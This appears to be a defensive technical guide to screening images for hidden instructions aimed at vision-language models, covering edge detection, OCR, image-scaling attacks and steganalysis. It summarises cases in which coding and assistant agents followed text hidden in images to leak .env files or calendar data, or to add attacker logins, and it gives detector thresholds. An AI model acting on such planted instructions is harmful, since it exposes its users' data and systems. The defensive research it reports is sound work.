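After the file checks, the screen decodes the image and looks for content that a model can read but a person is likely to miss, most of which is text. It uses edge density to quickly find areas that might contain writing, then tries to read them with text recognition. Both checks should run on the image at the size the model will receive.

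### Calculating edge density

The program first converts the picture to greyscale. The usual formula is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, which gives most weight to green because the eye is most sensitive to it.

Next it applies the Sobel filter, which estimates how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. To get Gx, the filter adds the brightness of the three neighbours on the right, counting the middle one twice, and subtracts the same sum for the three on the left. It does the same for the neighbours below and above to get Gy, then combines the two as √(Gx² + Gy²). A pixel counts as an edge if this value exceeds a threshold, and edge density is the share of pixels that are edges.

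Suppose a grey area of value 200 meets an area of value 230 along a vertical line. At the boundary, Gx is (230 + 460 + 230) − (200 + 400 + 200) = 120 and Gy is 0. With a threshold of 100, the pixel counts as an edge. In general, a straight step of h grey levels gives a response of 4h.

The screen should calculate edge density separately for small tiles, because a short message barely changes the figure for the whole image. For example, if 30% of the pixels in a 300 × 64 caption are edges, the caption raises the density of a 1920 × 1080 screenshot by less than 0.3 percentage points. A 64 × 64 tile inside the caption has a density of about 30%.

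Overlaid text and patches of strong noise both raise edge density. Random noise with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels puts about 63% of pixels above the edge threshold of 100. Some attacks use visible patches of this kind, but most optimised perturbations are much weaker and need separate detectors.

Many innocent pictures, such as scanned contracts, screenshots of code and photographs of hedges, score just as high because they are full of sharp edges. A high score therefore doesn't justify blocking an image on a service whose users upload documents.

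The closest published test had discouraging results. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the tiles of a picture-collage attack from harmless photo tiles of the same size. They used entropy and JPEG file size, which, like edge density, measure how busy a tile is. They scored each measure by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack tile scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Entropy alone had an AUC of 0.42, so the attack tiles tended to have slightly lower entropy than the harmless photos. Entropy and file size together reached 0.68, but a cutoff that caught 80% of the attack tiles also flagged 76% of the harmless ones.

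Edge density is more useful for deciding which parts of an image to examine. A screen can enlarge the tiles with the most edges and send them to text recognition, or flag a tile whose density is far above that of its neighbours, such as one containing a line of small print in a clear sky. The right threshold for flagging depends on how rare attacks are among the service's uploads.

### Text below the threshold

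A step of h grey levels gives a Sobel response of 4h, so a threshold of 100 misses text that differs from its background by less than 25 levels. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that six vision models each read text overlaid at 2% opacity in 18 to 20 of 20 trials. Text that faint differs from its background by at most about five grey levels, which gives a Sobel response of at most about 20, a fifth of the threshold.

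The test used one short, ordinary English phrase, so models might do worse on longer or less predictable text. Even so, a screen set at 100 misses text that current models can probably read.

Lowering the threshold works only on clean images. A threshold of 16 would catch a difference of five levels, but photographs contain camera noise. Random noise of two grey levels would make about 7% of pixels in a plain area count as edges, and noise of three levels would make about 31% count, which would hide the text.

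Screenshots and digital drawings have perfectly flat areas, so a low threshold suits them much better. The screening step can also stretch the contrast of each nearly uniform tile. If a tile's pixel values run only from 250 to 255, stretching them to span 0 to 255 turns invisible writing into black on white. Zhang and colleagues recommend contrast enhancement for screenshots, but describe it as partial protection.

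Converting an image to greyscale can also make text harder to detect. Pale yellow text on white might differ from its background by 100 levels in blue and not at all in red or green. Its greyscale difference is only 11.4, which gives a Sobel response of about 46, compared with 400 in the blue channel alone. Zhang and colleagues also hid content purely in colour, leaving brightness unchanged, and report that all the models they tested could still extract it. A screen should therefore run the Sobel filter on each colour channel separately.

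Text can have full contrast and still be invisible to a phone's user. Many phone displays have rounded corners, but a screenshot is a full rectangle that includes the pixels the corners cut off. On a Google Pixel 4, the hidden strip is about 78 pixels wide 12 pixels from the top, enough for a short command. All five phone-agent systems in the study read text placed in such areas. Edge detection may find this text, but it is simpler for the agent's developer to black out the corners before the model sees the screenshot.

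### How often models follow text in photographs

An attack using faint text works only if the model both reads the text and acts on it. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in everyday photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, and sent each picture to GPT-4-turbo five times. They counted an attack as successful when the model produced the attacker's chosen words instead of describing the photograph.

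Conspicuous purple text succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording. In a separate test, the success rate fell as the text got smaller: it was 38% at the largest size the researchers tried, 10% at two thirds of that size and zero at one third.

They then tried three ways of colouring the text to blend into the picture. Blending each pixel separately succeeded at most 10% of the time, probably because the letters lost their shape. Matching each letter to the patch behind it reached 25%. The best results came from a single colour 20 levels brighter than the average of a smooth area. This succeeded 41% of the time with one wording and 64% with a longer one, a difference that a screen measuring only visibility would miss.

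The 64% success rate probably overstates the danger to an agent that is working on a task. The researchers sent each picture without a user request, so the model had no competing instruction. They also tested GPT-4-turbo, which is an old model. Newer models read small text better but may be more resistant to instructions in images, and this experiment can't show which change matters more.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, did include a competing question. He asked Llava-Next-72B, an open model, to identify the breed in 500 photographs of cats and dogs, with four answers to choose from. The model was right 91% of the time on unaltered photographs. Zhu then added text naming one of the wrong breeds, changing no colour value by more than 8, 16 or 32 levels. The model gave the planted answer up to 37.6%, 65.4% and 76.6% of the time, respectively. Optimised perturbations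 computed on smaller or related models reached at most 12.6%, even at the 32-level limit.

The table puts both studies' faint text next to the Sobel response that it would produce on a flat background.

| Photographs and model | Difference from background (levels) | Sobel response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, Llava-Next-72B | 8 | 32 | 37.6% |
| Everyday scenes, GPT-4-turbo | 15 | 60 | 52% |
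| Pets, Llava-Next-72B | 16 | 64 | 65.4% |
| Everyday scenes, GPT-4-turbo | 20 | 80 | 64% |
| Pets, Llava-Next-72B | 32 | 128 | 76.6% |

Only the text in the last row would cross a threshold of 100. Stronger contrast helps the attacker but also makes the text easier to find, so an attacker who has to stay below a lower threshold will succeed less often.

Nagaraja and colleagues also tried text in exactly the average colour of its area, and it still succeeded 18% of the time. Such letters are presumably smooth shapes on a slightly textured surface, which would lower the edge density instead of raising it.

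In a preliminary test, Zhu found that all the models he tried could read plainly visible text in an image, but only the larger ones followed its instructions.

### Reading the text with OCR

Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds areas that look like lines of writing and converts the shapes into characters. Unlike an edge density check, OCR extracts the words, so the screen can pass them to the filter it uses for typed input.

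The filter has to consider the extracted text together with the picture and the user's request, not just look for forbidden words. *DIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on vision-language models, used single keywords such as "gun", "steal" and "overdose" and points out that a word list would flag many innocent pictures containing them. A drug safety poster, for example, may well include "overdose". An instruction to email a file is normal in a screenshot of a to-do list that the user asked the agent to work through, but suspicious in a holiday photograph.

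OCR also often misses text that the model can read. DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells security software for AI systems, announced an attack called InkJect on 1 July 2026. The company placed instructions in an image stored in a public code repository, then asked a model to build something using that repository. It found that skewing the text or distorting its perspective defeated OCR scanning, while the models still read the text correctly. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

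DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible, but its announcement gives no success rates and doesn't name the OCR software it defeated. The company also has a product to sell. The finding is still plausible, because OCR programs are often designed for straight, level lines of print, while vision models are trained on photographs of signs and packaging taken at all angles.

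Attackers can also get around OCR by splitting the text. Schneider describes FigStep, an attack that shows a model a picture of a request it would refuse as typed text. OpenAI responded with a detector that reads the text and applies its usual content filters to it. The researchers then divided the words among several smaller images so no fragment looked harmful. A screen should therefore join the text from all parts of an input, and from all the images in a message, before judging it.

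The screen can narrow the remaining gap by running OCR on several versions of the picture, including one with stretched contrast and one for each colour channel. It can also use a vision model as the reader, ideally the same model that the screen protects, because the screen needs to find the text that model can read. This reader might obey a hidden instruction instead of copying it out, so it should have no tools or access to private data, and its transcript should go to a separate filter that never sees the image. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend OCR as a defence, but their experiments measured only the attack, so they don't show how much of the faint text OCR would catch.

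Sometimes the problem is that nobody reads the image. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (13 July 2026) describes a demonstration by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. The researchers put instructions in a PNG in a software project and referred to the image in AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. An agent working on a later task then followed the instructions in the image.

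According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, two AI code reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged the same attack when it was in plain text. The instruction told an agent to leak the project's .env file, which usually holds passwords and access keys. After the researchers moved it into the PNG, the remaining text only asked the agent to work out a value from the image, which looks like a routine step.

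A project can close this gap by running OCR on every proposed image and giving reviewers the extracted text alongside the code. Since the reviewers recognised the plain-text version, they would probably recognise the transcript too, if the OCR could read the picture.

### Images that change when resized

An image-scaling attack, in which the payload appears only after shrinking, gets past all these checks if they examine the original.

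The attack works because many resizing methods ignore most of the original pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one original pixel for each pixel of the result. Shrinking a picture from 1024 × 1024 to 256 × 256 this way keeps one pixel in sixteen. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can control the whole result by changing only those.

If every fourth pixel in a row has a value of 220 and the rest have a value of 20, the average brightness is 70, so a person sees a dark area with a faint texture. A program that takes every fourth pixel may pick only the bright ones and produce a row of 220s. This effect, called aliasing, occurs when a program samples a pattern too coarsely to capture its changes.

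More elaborate resizing methods are still vulnerable. Bicubic resizing calculates each new pixel from a 4 × 4 block of original pixels, giving most weight to those near the centre. When it shrinks a picture to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel should represent 64 original pixels, but without extra smoothing the method uses only 16. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) describe the attacker's task as finding the smallest change to the original picture that makes the shrunken version match a chosen target. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, but nothing about the model.

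*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, shows that this works against real products. In its attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, and the shrunken copy contained an instruction that made the assistant send the user's calendar data to an attacker. The assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the default configuration approved every action without asking the user.

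Trail of Bits also succeeded against Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, another company's agent. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture, which looked normal. The team identified each service's resizing method by sending it test images, so keeping the method secret offers little protection.

Attackers succeed more often when they can adjust their images according to the model's responses. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and reached a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

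#### Detecting the change

A screening tool can shrink an image to the model's input size, enlarge it again and compare it with the original. An ordinary image comes back blurred but recognisable, while a manipulated one becomes a different picture, with large differences between corresponding pixels. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) also describes a version that compares only how often each brightness level occurs. This version is easier to fool because two different pictures can have similar proportions of light and dark.

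Quiring and colleagues developed a second approach that looks for regular spacing. The attacker has to change pixels at fixed intervals, and a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of repeating waves, turns this regularity into sharp peaks. Their method calculates where the peaks must fall. For an image shrunk to 256 × 256, they lie at multiples of 256 steps from the centre of the spectrum. An earlier method counted peaks anywhere and did badly, because ordinary patterns such as fences and fabrics produce peaks too.

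A third approach compares the pixels that the resizing program will use with their neighbours. Replacing those pixels with typical nearby values changes an innocent picture little, but removes the hidden image from a manipulated one.

The best methods caught 99% to 100% of cases when an attacker replaced the entire shrunken picture. When the attacker changed only a small area, the Fourier method caught 90% and the pixel comparisons at least three quarters. The results for small changes are probably the better guide to detecting a hidden line of text, although these experiments involved image classifiers, not models that read text. Attackers who knew about the Fourier method could evade it, while the pixel comparisons remained effective, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both.

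#### Text that does not depend on skipped pixels

Zhao and colleagues built images whose hidden instruction survives even when resizing uses every pixel. The letters are part of the broad light and dark areas of a busy scene, such as foliage or woven fabric. At full size, the fine detail distracts from the letters, but shrinking the image removes that detail and leaves the letters.

Area scaling, which resizes an image by averaging all its pixels, defeats the sampling attack but not this one. In the researchers' tests, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with area scaling and 68% without it. JPEG compression, blurring and masking random parts of the image also made almost no difference. Shrinking and enlarging the image would probably reveal little, because the broad shapes are also in the original.

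Their own detector, ScaleGuard, has a model read each image at full size and in nine smaller versions. It rejects the image if the model consistently finds text in the smaller versions that it didn't find at full size. This reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against attackers who had retrained their image generator once to evade it, ScaleGuard reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

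The detector flagged none of 110 clean images, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. It also needs ten readings per image, which is a lot for a busy service.

Few services need to accept that drawback. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on pictures that the researchers had shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, but only 17.7% of the time at 128 × 128 and 5.6% at 336 × 336. The main chat services normally send their models larger images than that. Applications that use thumbnails are more exposed.

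#### Controlling what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users a preview of exactly what the model will receive. If shrinking is necessary, the developer should use area scaling, do it before the edge and OCR checks, and keep the result within the service's size limit. If the result is over the limit, the service will resize it again and the model will receive a version that hasn't been checked.

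This is simpler and more reliable than detecting manipulation, because it doesn't matter how the attacker produced the hidden text. Detection is still useful for identifying who is sending such images and for cleaning up existing collections. Agents may crop or resize a file themselves, and each new version needs its own check.

### Pictures that mean something without text

Some images carry an instruction without any writing. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes experiments by the company's red team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. The team showed models picture puzzles. In one, a printer, a waving person and a globe stood for a command to print "hello world", and the models wrote the program. In others, a cat next to a document stood for "cat", the Unix command that displays a file, and a bin next to a document stood for deleting a file.

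OCR finds nothing in these pictures because they contain no words. They have the same edge density as any row of icons, and they look the same at every size. NVIDIA's examples show that a screen can't rely on finding text. They don't show how often a model would follow such a puzzle while working on an unrelated request, and NVIDIA gives no success rates.

Chen and colleagues found a related effect in jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They kept the harmful requests the same but swapped the accompanying pictures between them, so that the pictures no longer matched the requests. On one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points, even though entropy, file size and the number of tiles stayed the same. The other models showed no clear effect or gave results that were hard to interpret. The effect on Qwen3-VL-8B came from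 the relation between the picture and the request, which can't be measured from the picture alone.

NVIDIA therefore recommends checking what the model is about to do. An agent that misreads a row of icons as a command to delete a file still has to call a tool to delete it, and the developer can require the user's approval at that point.

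## Detecting least-significant-bit replacement

LSB replacement, which overwrites the last bit of each chosen value with a bit of the message, leaves a statistical trace that a program can measure without the original picture. The trace is strong for long messages but usually too weak to notice for a message of one or two sentences. A better check for such short messages is to collect the last bits in every likely order and look for readable text.

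These checks matter mainly where an agent or another program can open the original file. They have to run on that file before any resizing, and they suit only lossless formats. The choice of decoder also matters, because browsers can alter the colour values of partly transparent pictures, and a screen that decoded files in a browser could end up testing bits the sender didn't write. ST3GG includes its own PNG reader for this reason.

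### Why replacement leaves a trace

Writing a 1 into the last bit of 100 makes it 101, and writing a 0 into the last bit of 101 makes it 100. Replacement never turns 100 into 99 or 101 into 102. In general, an even value 2k can only change to 2k + 1, and 2k + 1 can only change to 2k, so the total number of samples with either value stays the same.

A compressed or encrypted message contains about as many ones as zeros, so replacement changes about half of the values it touches. If a picture has more 100s than 101s, more 100s become 101s than the reverse, and the two counts move closer together. At an embedding rate of q bits per value, the expected new count of a value is (1 − q/2) times its old count plus q/2 times the old count of its partner, the value that differs from it only in the least significant bit (Pak, 2013, *IDC Lecture 15*).

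Suppose a picture has 620 pixels of value 100 and 380 of value 101. If a message replaces the least-significant bits of half the pixels, the expected number of pixels with value 100 is 0.75 × 620 + 0.25 × 380 = 560, which leaves 440 with value 101. If the message replaces the least-significant bit of every pixel, both counts are about 500.

### The chi-square test

Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, turned this drift into a test. The chi-square test on a file's bytes asks whether all 256 counts are equal, but this one compares only the two counts within each pair. With n₂ₖ as the count of the even value and mₖ as the average of the pair's two counts, it computes

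χ² = Σ (n₂ₖ − mₖ)² / mₖ

over all the pairs that occur. For the pair in the example, mₖ is 500 at every embedding rate. The untouched picture gives (620 − 500)² / 500 = 28.8.

| Embedding rate | Expected count of 100 | Expected count of 101 | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 620 | 380 | 28.8 |
| 0.08 | 610 | 390 | 24.4 |
| 0.5 | 560 | 440 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Counts vary by chance, so a fully overwritten pair seldom splits exactly 500 to 500, and its term in the sum averages about 0.5. The program converts the sum into the probability that a fully overwritten picture would give a sum at least that large. A probability close to 1 suggests a message, while a clean picture with uneven pairs gives a probability close to 0.

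The test works well when the sender writes the message in order from the first pixel. The program can then test the first 1% of the picture, the first 2% and so on. The probability stays near 1 while the tested part contains only overwritten pixels, then drops once the tested part extends past the end of the message. The point where it drops gives the message's approximate length. By a rough calculation, if the counts in each pair typically differ as much as 550 and 450 do, about 6,000 overwritten pixels, or a message of about 700 bytes, are enough to distinguish overwritten pixels from untouched ones.

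Scattering the same message over the whole picture defeats this approach. A 10,000-byte message uses 8% of the pixels in a one-megapixel greyscale picture. Writing it in order completely evens out the counts in the first 80,000 pixels, whereas scattering it lowers the example term only from 28.8 to 24.4. An analyst who never saw the original cannot tell that the term used to be higher.

Some pictures also have nearly equal pairs before anything is hidden in them. If the brightness counts form a smooth curve, a pair might have 3,950 and 3,850 pixels. Its term is 0.64, close to the 0.5 that a full message produces. Powell (2020) reports in *Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis* that this natural variation limits the test on scattered messages to embedding rates of around one bit per pixel. In *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, Westfeld detected messages at rates down to about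 0.2 bits per pixel in colour pictures by combining the values into fewer categories before testing.

### RS analysis

Messages scattered across an image became much easier to detect once analysts looked at neighbouring pixels together. *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2001) introduced RS analysis, named after the "regular" and "singular" groups of pixels it counts.

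The program divides the picture into small groups, such as four pixels in a row. It measures how smooth each group is by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a lower total means a smoother group. It then changes some of the pixels slightly and measures again.

The program can flip a pixel in two ways. The ordinary flip swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 10 with 11 and so on, as replacement does. The shifted flip swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 11 with 12 and so on, which replacement can never do. A mask determines which pixels in the group to flip. For example, the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) flips only the middle two. A group is called regular if flipping makes it rougher and singular if flipping makes it smoother. The program ignores groups whose smoothness stays the same.

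The group (10, 11, 11, 10) has a smoothness of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The ordinary flip turns both 11s into 10s, giving (10, 10, 10, 10) with a smoothness of 0, so the group is singular under this flip. The shifted flip turns both 11s into 12s, giving (10, 12, 12, 10) with a smoothness of 4, so the group is regular under this flip.

In an ordinary photograph, small changes usually add roughness, so regular groups outnumber singular ones. This surplus should be about the same for both flips, because nothing in a natural scene depends on whether a brightness value is odd or even. Fridrich and her colleagues tested a large collection of pictures and found that this held closely for digital camera images and most scans.

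A hidden message makes the two surpluses diverge. Replacement has already shuffled values within their pairs, so another ordinary flip is as likely to smooth a group as to roughen it, and the surplus under that flip shrinks towards zero. The surplus under the shifted flip grows. For example, the shifted flip smooths the trio (11, 12, 11) by turning the middle value into 11. If replacement changes that trio to (10, 13, 11), the shifted flip turns 13 into 14 and makes the trio rougher, so a singular group has become regular.

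#### Estimating the length

The program can calculate the message length from the size of this divergence. A message that fills a share p of the pixels flips about p/2 of the last bits. The program measures both surpluses in the picture as it stands, then flips every last bit and measures both again. Fridrich and colleagues found that the ordinary surplus follows a curve that reaches zero when half the bits have flipped, while the shifted surplus follows a nearly straight line. The program extends the curve and the line back to where they meet, which represents the picture without a hidden message.

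Let a and b be the ordinary surplus before and after flipping every bit, and let c and d be the shifted surplus before and after. The program solves

2(a + b)x² + (c − d − b − 3a)x + a − c = 0

takes the root closer to zero, and calculates p = x / (x − ½). As an example, suppose that a = 0.156, b = −0.124, c = 0.21 and d = 0.29. The equation becomes 0.064x² − 0.424x − 0.054 = 0, which gives x = −0.125 and p = 0.2. The message fills 20% of the pixels.

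#### How accurate it is

In a colour photograph that had been a JPEG, a hidden message filling 5% of the capacity flipped about 2.45% of the least significant bits. RS analysis estimated between 2.41% and 2.85%, depending on the colour channel and the program used to hide the message.

The method did worse on a small scanned photograph. Although the photograph contained no hidden message, the method estimated that 2.4% to 2.6% of the bits had flipped, which corresponds to a message of about 2,300 bytes.

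Across 331 greyscale JPEG images without messages, RS analysis's false estimates of message length had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels. Fridrich and colleagues concluded that the method can't detect messages below 0.005 bits per pixel in high-quality images, which is 625 bytes in a one-megapixel greyscale picture. A message at that limit is about as large as the typical false estimate, so a screen that flagged it would also flag many clean pictures. With a threshold at three standard deviations, or 1.5%, the shortest detectable message in the same picture would be about 1,900 bytes.

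If the errors followed a normal distribution, that threshold would flag about one clean picture in 740. A sample of 331 is too small to confirm this, and later work suggests that the real rate is higher. In *Derivation of Error Distribution in Least Squares Steganalysis*, Ker explained why a closely related estimator produces extreme outliers on some clean pictures. In *Analyzing Quantitative Detectors for Content-Adaptive Steganography*, Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich note that such outliers raise the false-alarm rate when an analyst uses the estimated message length to decide whether a picture contains a message.

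RS analysis is less accurate when the message sits in one part of the image, so Fridrich and colleagues suggest applying it to a window that slides across the image. The screen should also test each colour channel separately, because combining the channels dilutes a message hidden only in the blue channel to a third of its strength.

### Sample pairs analysis

Dumitrescu, Wu and Wang (2003), in *Detection of LSB Steganography via Sample Pair Analysis*, developed a similar method that examines pairs of neighbouring pixels. They also proved that RS analysis with groups of two pixels rests on the same assumption.

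Flipping the last bit of the second value in a pair of neighbours would move the two values either closer together or further apart. Let W be the share of all neighbouring pairs whose values differ and would move further apart, and N the share whose values would move closer together. In an untouched photograph, W and N are about equal. Replacement raises N, partly because it often turns two equal neighbours, such as 10 and 10, which count towards neither share, into 10 and 11, which count towards N because flipping the last bit of the 11 would make them equal again.

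The program also counts C, the share of neighbours whose values are equal or belong to the same pair, such as 10 and 11. It then solves

½Cp² + (2W − 1)p + N − W = 0

for the message length p. If W is 39%, N is 42.8% and C is 30%, the equation is 0.15p² − 0.22p + 0.038 = 0. Its smaller solution is p = 0.2, so the message again fills 20% of the pixels.

In tests on 29 photographs, the estimates were off by 2.3 percentage points on average at every message length tried. The researchers flagged any picture with an estimate above 1.8%. This threshold missed 11% of the messages that filled 3% of the pixels and none of the longer ones, but it also flagged 4 of the 29 clean pictures (13.8%). RS analysis performed almost identically. Hiding the message only where neighbouring values differ did not help the sender much, and at the 3% level the miss rate fell slightly, to 8.3%.

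Powell reports that later refinements detect messages of about 3% to 5%, and that triples analysis, which examines three neighbouring pixels at a time, detects messages of about 4% with fewer false alarms on uncompressed images. Its advantage is greater on images that have been JPEG-compressed.

### Weighted stego-image analysis

*On estimation of secret message length in LSB steganography* (Fridrich and Goljan, 2004) describes a method that predicts each value from its neighbours and checks whether the errors are biased in the direction that replacement would cause.

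Let s be a pixel's value, s′ the same value with its last bit flipped, and t its predicted value. The estimated message length is twice the average of (s − s′)(s − t). For an unchanged pixel, the product is about as likely to be negative as positive. For a changed pixel, it averages 1, because replacement moved the value one level in the direction of s − s′. A message that fills 20% of the pixels changes 10% of them, so the average is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2.

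The accuracy depends on how good the predictions are. If they are typically off by five levels, random error in a one-megapixel picture is about 2 × 5 / √1,000,000, or 1%. If they are off by two levels, it is 0.4%, and a threshold of three times that error corresponds to a message of about 1,500 bytes. This figure is optimistic because it ignores any bias in the picture itself. Quadrupling the number of pixels halves the percentage error, so the shortest detectable message only doubles.

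The method predicts pixels best in smooth areas, so it gives those pixels more weight. Perfectly flat areas can then receive enormous weights and make the calculation unstable. Ker and Böhme proposed more moderate weights, but *Statistical Detection of LSB Matching Using Hypothesis Testing Theory* (2012) found that these tended to worsen the detection of replacement in its experiments.

Ker (2007), in *A Weighted Stego Image Detector for Sequential LSB Replacement*, adapted weighted stego-image analysis to messages written in order from the start of the file, which the most sensitive detectors handle badly. His version was typically ten times more accurate on such messages than the standard one. Schöttle, Korff and Böhme (2012), in *Weighted stego-image steganalysis for naive content-adaptive embedding*, called the method the state of the art for estimating LSB replacement, but added that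 its strongest versions do poorly when the sender hides the message only in the parts of a picture where changes are hardest to detect.

### Results on a larger collection

Boehm (2014) ran the largest of these comparisons for *StegExpose*, a free tool that combines several tests. He used 10,000 clean pictures from Flickr and 5,200 with messages hidden by four programs. The table gives each test's AUC (0.5 for guessing), how often the software returned a result, and how long it took.

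| Test | AUC | Files with a result | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.819 | 95.6% | 0.07 |
| Sample pairs | 0.914 | 42.3% | 0.14 |
| Primary sets (a related test) | 0.933 | 54.0% | 0.05 |
| RS analysis | 0.944 | 99.9% | 1.08 |
| Average of all four | 0.959 | 100% | 1.20 |

The sample pairs software returned no result for more than half of the files. This may be a fault of that particular program, but a screen should record a file with no result as untested, not clean.

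With the default threshold, the combined test caught 90.4% of the stego files and flagged 10.8% of the clean ones. With a much stricter threshold, it caught 24.0% and flagged 0.04%. On a service that receives 100,000 clean lossless pictures a day, the default threshold would raise 10,800 false alarms a day and the stricter one would raise 40.

These figures are for large messages. The payloads averaged 13.8% of the uncompressed size of the picture, more than the 12.5% needed to fill every least-significant bit. Even the smallest set averaged 2.5%, enough to fill a fifth of those bits. All the pictures had also been JPEG files before Boehm converted them, and Fridrich and colleagues found that RS analysis is particularly accurate on such images. A short message in a picture straight from a camera sensor would be much harder to find.

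Boehm also offers a faster mode, which runs the quick tests first and stops testing a file as soon as its average score falls below the threshold. It took 0.34 seconds per file, with an AUC of 0.942. A real service would probably save more time than his test did, because most uploads are clean, while a third of his test files carried a message.

### Pictures that mislead the tests

All of these tests assume that the picture is a natural scene in which odd and even values play the same role. Computer-made images often break this assumption. Dithering, for example, imitates an in-between grey by scattering pixels of the two nearest levels. A random, even mixture of 200 and 201 gives a chi-square term close to 0, and the sample pairs equation gives p = 1. Both results indicate a full message, although the picture contains none. If the mixture is 201 and 202 instead, the chi-square test detects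 no message and the sample pairs equation has no solution between 0 and 1.

Saturated areas, such as an overexposed sky, tend to make sample pairs analysis find a message that isn't there, and can make the chi-square test miss a real one. In the middle of the range, neighbouring pixels with values such as 200 and 201, which belong to the same pair, balance neighbours such as 201 and 202, which don't. At the top, 254 and 255 belong to the same pair, but there is no 256 to provide the balance that sample pairs analysis relies on. The same happens at the bottom with 0 and 1. In the chi-square test, if 50,000 pixels have the value 255 and 1,000 have the value 254, that pair alone adds about 23,500 to the sum, which can hide a message in the rest of the picture. The screen should leave out pixels at either end of the range.

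Fridrich and colleagues found larger errors on noisy images, small images and scans of half-toned prints, which are made of tiny dots. JPEG compression helps the analyst, even if someone later saves the picture as a PNG, because JPEG's rounding leaves a pattern that very small changes disturb. The analyst can check whether a JPEG decoder could have produced the pixel values. Pictures that store colours as positions in a palette, as GIFs do, need separate handling because neighbouring positions may stand for unrelated colours.

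A sender can also prepare a misleading picture on purpose. Powell adjusted the cover before hiding the message, so that replacement brought the statistics back to normal. In pictures that had been through JPEG compression, he could hide an average of 0.21 bits per colour value, or about 79,000 bytes in a one-megapixel colour image, without pair and triples analysis detecting it. When he prepared 1,000 pictures to defeat only sample pairs analysis, triples analysis still detected the message in almost all of them.

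### Looking at the bits and trying to read them

An analyst can also look at the last bits directly, by showing each 0 as black and each 1 as white. Flat areas of a screenshot or drawing then appear solid black or white, and a message written in order appears as a band of noise at the top. Because this check takes a person's time and doesn't help much with photographs, whose last bits look like noise anyway, it is best kept for files that another check has flagged.

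Trial extraction is more useful for short messages. The program collects the last bits in each arrangement a hiding tool is likely to use and checks whether the result is readable text or begins with a known file signature. ST3GG offers 15 combinations of colour channels and one to eight bits per value, or 120 arrangements in simple pixel order.

Failure First found that ST3GG's own detector, ALLSIGHT, which can read messages written in order, missed three other kinds of hiding:

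- messages scattered in a random order, unless the analyst had the seed (the number that generates the order);
- messages that hop between colour channels in a secret pattern;
- messages in "Ghost Mode", which encrypts the text, scrambles the bits and adds random ones.

Failure First did not fully test the scattered order, because a fault in the toolkit made those messages impossible to decode even with the seed. The conclusion still holds, since there are far too many possible orders to search. But a short seed or a common password could be guessed. If the seed were a 32-bit number and each attempt took a millisecond, a single computer could try every seed in about 50 days. ST3GG's developers plan to add a tool that guesses passwords from a word list.

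Methods that defeat trial extraction can make the statistical tests more effective. Half of the bits that Ghost Mode writes are random decoys, so a 1,000-byte payload changes as many pixels as an ordinary 2,000-byte message. Encryption also gives the message the even mix of ones and zeros that the chi-square test relies on. ST3GG now includes RS and sample pairs analysis, but its developers list calibrating them for real pictures as future work, so defenders who use them have to find suitable thresholds.

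Messages can also occupy the second-lowest bit or a higher one. To check for these, the screen can drop the last bit of every value and rerun the same tests.

### The shortest message each check can find

Unless otherwise noted, the table's figures are for a one-megapixel greyscale picture with one bit hidden per pixel. The figures for weighted stego-image analysis and for the chi-square test on messages written in order come from the rough calculations above, not from measurements.

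| Check | What it returns | Shortest message it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, message in order | A probability for each part of the picture | About 700 bytes, more if the counts are smooth |
| Chi-square, message scattered | A probability for the whole picture | About 125,000 bytes, or 25,000 in a colour picture with Westfeld's version |
| RS analysis | An estimated message length | 625 bytes at best, about 1,900 with few false alarms |
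| Sample pairs analysis | An estimated message length | About 3,750 bytes |
| Weighted stego-image analysis | An estimated message length | About 1,500 bytes |
| Looking at the bits | An image for a person to judge | One or two rows of a flat drawing, 125 to 250 bytes |
| Trial extraction | The message itself | About 48 bytes of plain text written in order |

An instruction to an agent can be short. Failure First's sample payload is 142 bytes, which fills 0.11% of the pixels in such a picture, less than a quarter of the lowest level at which RS analysis can work. The statistical tests are best at finding bulk data, such as a program or an archive. Trial extraction is the better method for finding instructions. If the sender scatters the message to avoid this, the seed must also reach the agent, so the screen can still look for the seed.

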